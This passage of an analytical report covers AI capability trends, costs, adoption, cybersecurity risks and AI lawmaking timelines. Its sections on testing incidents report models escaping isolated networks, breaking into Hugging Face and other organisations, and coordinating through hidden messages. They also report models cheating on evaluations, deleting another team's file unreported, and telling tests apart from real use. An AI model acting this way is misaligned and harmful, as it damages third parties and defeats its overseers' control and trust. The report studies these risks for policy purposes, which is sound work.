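Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. This can happen even as the price of reaching a fixed score falls, because each new record is a higher score. If the price of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the record costs ten times as much as before. In an extreme case from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI.

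Some of the progress on benchmarks comes from spending more. Among the models worth buying, the odds of answering the science questions correctly rose about 3.7-fold a year, but only about twofold at a constant price, which is roughly half the progress on a logarithmic scale. Price made much less difference in mathematics and programming. The science finding is less certain for the best models. Adjusting for price did not change the trend among the seven models that set records in science, but seven are too few to separate the effect of price from that of date.

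Customers who wait pay much less for the same performance. In mathematics, a model that cost 10 cents to run on the benchmark matched what a $1 model had achieved about three months earlier.

### How quickly open-weight models follow

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Under Naam's rule, every five points double the length of task a model can handle, so an open model 8 points behind can handle tasks about a third as long.

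Other tests give longer lags. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and put it about 8 months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months as of October. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 4 to 7 months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). These estimates range from 4 to 8 months partly because of the choice of tests, since a model tuned to popular benchmarks will look closer to the frontier than it is.

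Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December 2026, fits this range. Shivam (2026) reports in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* that Ergo beat GPT-5.5 on Amazon's own programming test but trailed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5. GPT-5.5 came out in late April, so on this test Ergo was at most about seven months behind OpenAI. Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable model for security work. One reason Ergo costs less is that it uses only about 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion weights for each token.

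Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, was a close rival to Ergo. Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* reports Amazon's figures for the average cost of a programming task, which were $1.41 with Ergo and $1.58 with Kimi. Kimi scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, another coding test, and Ergo scored 74.2%.

A cheaper model does not always make the finished work cheaper. Suppose one model costs $1.40 per attempt and succeeds 65% of the time, while another costs $14 and succeeds 85% of the time. Counting only the models' fees, each success costs about $2 with the first model and $16 with the second. If a programmer must also spend $50 worth of time checking each attempt, those figures rise to $79 and $75. Buyers therefore have reason to pay for the best model as long as people have to check its work.

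### Whether the output is good enough to use

METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. METR paid four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models, without telling them which changes came from AI. It also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted.

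The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so their judgement was far from consistent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, acceptance averaged 24 points below the automatic score. Some rejected changes were badly written or did not follow the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem.

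Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that programmers often write them to check one particular solution, so a different correct solution can fail. This was rare in METR's sample, where the maintainers looked at rejected changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one problem.

METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what AI can do, because each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. In later tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, METR judged that the maintainer would accept about 70% of the best models' improvements. The tasks are too different for the two figures to show a trend, but in both cases a customer still needs someone to check the work.

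### What companies get from better tools

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer completed. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so the researchers regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

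Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. Developers gained about 12% when they started, and the rest came as they used the tools more. Two other methods, which compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet started, gave estimates of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

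The larger volume of code changed how the company checked it. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure would miss code that works now but will be hard to maintain. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

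Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856. Pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Although the price of a given level of AI ability was falling, the bill rose because developers used the tool far more.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effect of AI tools from code to finished software. They combined public data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI at the time of the match might have been using it privately. The table gives the combined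 effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

| Output | Level after adopting AI, relative to without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases of software | 1.3× |

Commits rose 180% and releases only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by bottlenecks, since people still have to review code and decide what to release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and they estimate that the two are poor substitutes (an elasticity of 0.25). If both inputs count equally, which is a simplification, the formula for one stage is

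output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. To go further, companies have to make the human stage faster or hand it to AI. The company that He and colleagues studied did this with code review, so the bottleneck is not permanent.

Demirer and colleagues tracked four app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no rise in total use during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. Quartz (2026) adds that code can take weeks or months to ship and that agents that work alone became widely available only in mid-2025, so part of the gap may close with time. The marketplace data also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

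Some finished projects are much larger than these averages suggest. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and one engineer supervising Claude finished the job in 11 days. This kind of work suits AI because the old program already defines what the new one must do, which removes much of the human judgement that slows other projects. The Bun project is also a single success that its author chose to publish, so it is better evidence of what AI can do than of what a typical company will get.

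### Models held back from general sale

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and restricted it to a group of technology companies, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported. Willison explains that Anthropic judged the model so good at finding software flaws that it wanted to give the industry time to prepare. The group included Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 other organisations, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model, its first for a model that was not commercially available.

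The public got a similar model nine weeks after the announcement. Anthropic added safeguards that block or limit help with risky tasks and sold the result as Claude Fable 5, which reached Amazon's cloud service on 9 June. Three days later, AWS reports, Anthropic asked Amazon to cut off every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with a US export control directive. The products people could buy suddenly became worse, even though Anthropic still knew how to build the better one. Later versions went back on sale.

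The price also fell. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an independent guide, lists the original model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Within eight months, the stronger Mythos 5.2 cost 68% less, at $8 and $40.

A rule that applied only to models on general sale would not have covered Mythos Preview during those nine weeks, when dozens of large organisations were using it. A rule about paid access might not have covered it either, since Anthropic funded the partners' use. Neither rule would cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, and the acceleration METR found at Anthropic is clear only when unreleased models are included.

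It also matters which version counts as the product. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable is public and only vetted organisations can use Mythos. A regulator that tested Fable would learn how well its safeguards work, but much less about what the model can do without them. Anthropic publishes cybersecurity scores only for Mythos.

Restricting a model also keeps its abilities from the public only temporarily. If open-weight developers stay six or seven months behind in cybersecurity, anyone will be able to download a model with similar cybersecurity abilities after that time, even if the company keeps its own private.

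### Slow adoption is not slow progress

Slow adoption doesn't mean that AI is progressing slowly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output barely changed when the doubling target was announced, and developers needed about nine months of using AI to double their own output. An observer in the summer of 2025 could have concluded that AI had stalled, when the developers were still learning to use it.

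It is also hard to tell from output data when the models improved. The researchers found jumps after three major model releases, but they found an equally large jump after a made-up release date in August 2025, before any of the three had come out. The whole company was using AI more each month, which hid the effect of any single model.

The reverse mistake is to infer rapid progress from rapid adoption. He and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 70% of developers said they used AI every day in 2026. People can use an unchanged tool more because their employer tells them to or because they have learned its strengths. The flat use of new apps suggests that better models do not guarantee better results for users either.

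The measure that matters for regulation depends on the harm. Job losses would follow adoption, which can take years, but a single skilled user can misuse a model on the day it becomes available.

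## Judge whether stronger systems bring new risks

A forecast of stronger AI supports the case for new rules only if harm grows with capability, and some harms do not. A model that invents fewer facts gives fewer people wrong medical advice, so that risk shrinks as models improve. A company that sells its users' private conversations does the same damage however capable its chatbot is. But the harm from helping people break into computers grows with capability, because a model that cannot finish the job does little harm.

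For many harms, a better model lowers the risk in one way and raises it in another. It makes fewer mistakes, but people trust it with more important work, so each mistake can do more harm. Whether a new model adds risk depends on what it lets someone do that they couldn't already do with last year's model, a search engine or a hired expert. Researchers call this difference marginal risk. Cybersecurity is the best area for making this comparison, because official testers have been measuring AI's hacking ability since 2023.

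### What testers found in Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws in a few weeks. Many were critical, and they included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic measured the model's score at 83.1% on CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can exploit flaws in real software, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, scored 66.6%, so the failure rate roughly halved.

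The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model solved 73% of expert-level challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately flawed system and retrieving a hidden item. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

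With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even at 30%, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, a failed attempt may alert the victim, but AISI's simulated network had no security staff or monitoring. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* adds that the model could not reliably attack well-protected networks by itself. AISI's results are therefore evidence of a risk to poorly defended organisations, of which there are many, but they don't show how the model would do against a bank.

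The same ability helps defenders, as Anthropic stresses. A company can use the model to find flaws in its own software before criminals do. But finding a flaw protects people only once they install the fix, which can take months. The net effect depends on whether fixes spread before open-weight models catch up, which takes six or seven months.

### How far the testers predicted it

AISI predicted the direction of progress but underestimated its speed. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Over two years, that change raises the implied gain from eightfold to about 34-fold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

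Two companies' models beat the trend at about the same time, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain it. AISI could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump, but a later comparison suggests that rapid gains continued. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, compares that model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that Irregular wrote without planting a flaw or a route to the goal.

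| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Average success on a separate test of complete, multi-stage attacks rose from 27% to 59%. The systems still scored zero on the hardest work (last row).

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's Cybersecurity Capabilities* (ypyl, 2026) summarises Anthropic's explanation that the model's hacking skill came from general improvements in understanding code and reasoning, without targeted training. If that is right, a developer cannot avoid the risk by leaving hacking out of training, because any model that becomes much better at programming also becomes better at hacking. General trends in programming ability would then give some warning of the danger.

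### Models that broke into real systems

Simulations leave it unclear whether a model could attack a real organisation. Several did so in 2026, while their developers were testing them.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, inside a network with no direct internet connection. They found a previously unknown flaw in software on that network, got online and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the solutions. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability.

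OpenAI published a fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A research model that OpenAI never meant to sell was mainly responsible, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Agents that were supposed to work separately left messages for one another and divided up the work. ExploitGym has 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the set but 93% of the problems the agents discussed in their messages, so most of the trouble came from tasks that may have had no solution.

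Most of the agents already had the answer. They kept attacking because they had read public documents suggesting that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's own controls also failed. An agent first reached the internet on 26 May, but the security alert that exposed the affair came 54 days later, on 19 July. One internal team noticed some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not understand its significance.

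OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It is strong evidence that frontier models can break into a real technology company, which AISI's simulations could not establish. But it is a poor guide to how often commercially available models would do this, because OpenAI had removed safeguards and set tasks that rewarded hacking. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems, and used open-source AI models to reconstruct what had happened.

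The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left a route open. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the error involved Irregular, the company that later tested GPT-6 Astra.

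In the most serious of the three cases, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. The model eventually recognised that the system was probably real but carried on. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the host removed it. The third model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Two of the victims noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

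Anthropic called this closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (making a model's aims and conduct match what its developer intends). The misconfiguration explains how the models got online, but not why one of them continued after recognising a real target while another stopped. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi lists a critic's complaints, including one about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration and which it later walked back.

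The attacks on these organisations mostly used well-known weaknesses, so they are weaker evidence of new abilities than OpenAI's incident. OpenAI's models also had to find their own way out, whereas Anthropic's already had one.

Finding such cases was difficult. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found six runs that had gone wrong, or one in 23,500, but it missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. This suggests that few break-ins remain undiscovered, though most of the transcripts searched came from work that gave the model no reason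 to attack anyone.

British government testers had similar trouble. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents built on both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during an evaluation. Together, these cases make it hard to blame the problem on one company's carelessness.

### A safety case built on what models cannot do

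A safety case is a structured argument that a model is safe. Developers can argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that its training has given it good tendencies, or that monitoring would catch it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all three arguments. Its first claim about misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.

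METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

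The review was fairly light. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and had little independent means of checking the underlying facts. The company could also have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. The reviewers' criticisms are more informative than their agreement because they drew those criticisms from the company's own account.

A case that depends on weakness expires as models improve. An invented example makes the problem clear. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe undetected, a 20% chance that an able model would try, and a 25% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is

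0.02 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If the next model is much stronger and the first figure rises to 50%, the risk rises 25-fold to 2.5%, even if its training and safeguards are as good as before. To get back to 0.1%, the developer would have to cut both of the other figures fivefold, to 4% and 5%. It would also need evidence for both reductions, and METR found the existing evidence on those two figures thin.

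Evidence that a model is weak is also easier to collect than evidence that it will behave well. If a model repeatedly fails at a task it is trying to do, it probably cannot do it, but a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere, especially if it can recognise tests. In November 2026, METR researchers compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looks fake.

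According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its last two reports, and the tasks it uses to measure automated research have become too easy for its best models. The company acknowledges, as a limit of its argument, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

A November study, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was based on much better access to internal data. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low for the models of 15 July, but thought it plausible that these had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR estimates that Anthropic's development is running at about twice its old pace, so a conclusion about July's models can be out of date by the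 time reviewers publish it.

None of this shows that the risk is now high. Models' limited ability is a good reason for confidence while it lasts, and developers can replace it with better evidence about training and monitoring. But we can't assume that METR's conclusion will hold for a model of late 2027.

### Strong models that cheat less

Capability and good behaviour can improve together. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, or finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case where an agent had to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

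Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models on sale, cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, a weaker model from Google, cheated in 62.8%. Among the models tested, cheating did not simply rise with capability.

The result does not show that stronger models are naturally more honest, because the developers also differ. OpenAI and Anthropic built the seven models that cheated least. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, almost the same as Astra, which suggests that a company's training methods matter more than the size of the model. In July, AISI found that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations. It similarly concluded that training techniques substantially affect cheating and that raw capability explains only part of it, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's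 safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its rates as minimums because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some.

In a follow-up to its incidents, Anthropic also found that the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, though the company still called the rates concerning. The models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave in a real one.

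Even an agent that cheats in only 0.8% of runs has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks, if those tasks offer as many opportunities to cheat as Gray Swan's. The rate also doesn't measure how much harm the cheating does. OpenAI found that its models have taken more complex shortcuts as they have become more capable. A strong model that very rarely breaks into another company may do more harm than a weak one that often edits a test file.

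Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that Gray Swan's researchers regard cheating on small tasks as a sign of larger problems where more is at stake. That is plausible, but the tracker tests only whether models cheat on small tasks. Safety also has several dimensions. On prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the AI reads, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. It failed within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia.

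### Whether deployment decides the harm

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that harm depends mostly on how people deploy a system, including what access they give it and who checks its work. For example, a shop and a fraudster may ask a model for the same friendly email with a link, so the model often cannot distinguish them. Email filters, secure browsers and alert staff are better placed to stop the fraud. On this view, it is most useful to ask what a stronger model will have access to, which companies can limit.

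The incidents of 2026 partly support them. In each of Anthropic's cases, the model could do no damage until a configuration error connected it to the internet. OpenAI could have given its agents a way to abandon impossible tasks, and it has since tightened isolation and monitoring. Hugging Face caught the intruders while two other organisations noticed nothing, which suggests that ordinary defences still make a large difference.

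But capability affects how good those controls need to be. OpenAI had restricted its models' access to the internet, and they got around the restriction. A barrier that was adequate for last year's model may fail against this year's, so deployers have to keep improving their controls to maintain the same level of protection. The incidents also happened before the main model had any customers, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claim fits them only if deployment includes a developer's use of its own models.

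Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. According to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that a gap in the filters that screen for help with known chemical and biological weapons had gone undetected for eleven months. The failure was in deployment, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it makes such controls look less dependable.

Even filters that work as intended offer less protection against a user who keeps trying. On Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical misuse, a single attack attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. For Gemini 4 Neon, where single attempts succeeded 5.7% of the time, the chance would be about 95%. A company can reduce these odds by closing the accounts of people who keep trying, but the test does not measure that deployment control.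 An attacker who succeeded in the test would also still be some way from having a working weapon.

No one can cut off a person's access to a model they have already downloaded. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told reporters that a business hosting an open-weight model itself would want to know that it has reasonable alignment built in. A criminal would not want that alignment and could remove much of it. The remaining controls are the ones outside the model that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, such as patched software and vigilant staff. How much those controls have to withstand depends on how capable the downloaded model is.

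## Compare the speed of AI with the speed of lawmaking

A rule cannot reduce any of these risks until companies have to obey it. The table gives the lead times of the main European and American bills on advanced AI, measured from the first formal proposal to the day the rules take effect.

| Bill | First proposed | Signed or adopted | Duties begin | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | February 2025 to August 2028, in stages | 45 to 87 months |
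| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Never | – |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | February 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | 11 to 23 months |

These bills impose different kinds of rules. A transparency rule requires developers to publish or report information, while a binding safety rule lets an authority require tests or changes, or block a release. SB 1047, the only one of the four state bills that failed, came closest to a binding safety rule.

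### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* traces the Act to a strategy the Commission adopted in 2018. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The dates below come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* and include a postponement the EU adopted in July 2026.

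| Date | What applies | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and fines for those developers | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Duties for AI safety components in products, such as medical devices | 87 |

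Most of the Act's rules depend on what a system is for. The maker of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. A separate chapter covers frontier models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise. Developers of models in this category must test them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents.

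The figure of 51 months overstates how long the rules for frontier models took. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and negotiators wrote one after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The duties began about 32 months after ChatGPT's release.

The postponement covers only the high-risk systems. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), legislators attributed it to delays in writing technical standards and creating national authorities. Without standards, companies could not easily tell how to comply. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Postponing part of the Act took the EU 8 months, compared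 with 39 months to bring the Act into force.

A legislature can also add a rule quickly. The same regulation bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, little more than a year after the Commission proposed the package. A narrow ban on something almost everyone opposes needs less negotiation than a general law.

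### California's two attempts

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and required their developers to run safety tests, according to Brice's *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (2024). Before training began, developers would also have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to the bill text quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*.

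Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in The Hill, he wrote that its focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts that he then set up a group of experts to design an alternative.

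Wiener's next bill, SB 53, moved much faster. He introduced it on 7 January 2025 and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). It took effect in January 2026. SB 53 is a transparency law that mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers have 15 days to report an incident.

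SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53's lead time of 12 months leaves out SB 1047, the failed attempt before it. Counting from SB 1047, California took 23 months to get a law on frontier models into effect, and that law was weaker than the original bill. Any list of lead times understates the wait in this way, because it includes only bills that passed. If a legislature makes one 12-month attempt each year and half of the attempts succeed, it will fail once on average before succeeding, so the expected wait is 24 months. If only a quarter succeed, the expected wait is 48 months.

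### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with text closer to California's law. It also delayed the start date by about nine and a half months, from March 2026 (90 days after signing) to 1 January 2027.

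The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same triggers as California's law, 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. It requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including models it has not released.

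The law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which can add reporting duties by regulation. Changing the rules this way could be much quicker than passing a new bill.

Illinois was faster still. SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill on predatory loans, and senators replaced its contents with AI rules in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). A fairer date to count from is 3 February 2026, when Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed a separate bill with the same name at the Illinois General Assembly. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 five months later, on 6 July. Legislators could work quickly because they modelled much of it on the California and New York laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

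The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, uses the same triggers and 72-hour deadline. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. From 1 January 2028, they must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. No other state requires such audits.

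Neither law lets the state block a release because a model is dangerous. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on computing about every 13 minutes. A public lawsuit by an attorney general might worry a company more than the fine.

The reporting duty is also narrow. Both laws define a critical safety incident as one that causes death, injury or a catastrophe, or one in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke that deception does not count. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents hurt nobody and happened during a hacking test, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it unless regulators treated the agents' escape from their network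 as deception. OpenAI disclosed the break-in 15 days after Pritzker signed the Illinois law.

Delays in one state matter less when another already has a similar law. If a company publishes a framework online for California, people in New York can read it too. New York and Illinois add faster reports, a specialised office and audits. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

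### Counting only the time to pass a law

Lawmaking takes longer than the signature date, a common measure, suggests. Illinois took five months to reach a signature, which looks fast enough to keep up with AI, but its audits, the duty that goes furthest beyond what other states require, begin 18 months later.

If time horizons double every 7 months, the slower of the two trends, they will grow about 6 times in those 18 months. If they double every 3.5 months, they will grow about 35 times. A horizon of one 40-hour week would grow to about 6 weeks on the slower trend or 35 weeks on the faster one. The central estimate, a doubling every 4 months, gives about 23 weeks.

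The table applies the same calculation to the whole Illinois timetable.

| Milestone | Months since the first bill | Growth, 7-month doubling | Growth, 3.5-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signs | 5 | 1.6× | 2.7× |
| First duties begin | 11 | 3× | 9× |
| Frameworks and audits begin | 23 | 10× | 95× |

If the trends hold, models will be able to handle tasks 10 to 95 times as long when the audits begin as when Edly-Allen filed the first bill. Counting only up to the law's signing gives a figure of about three times.

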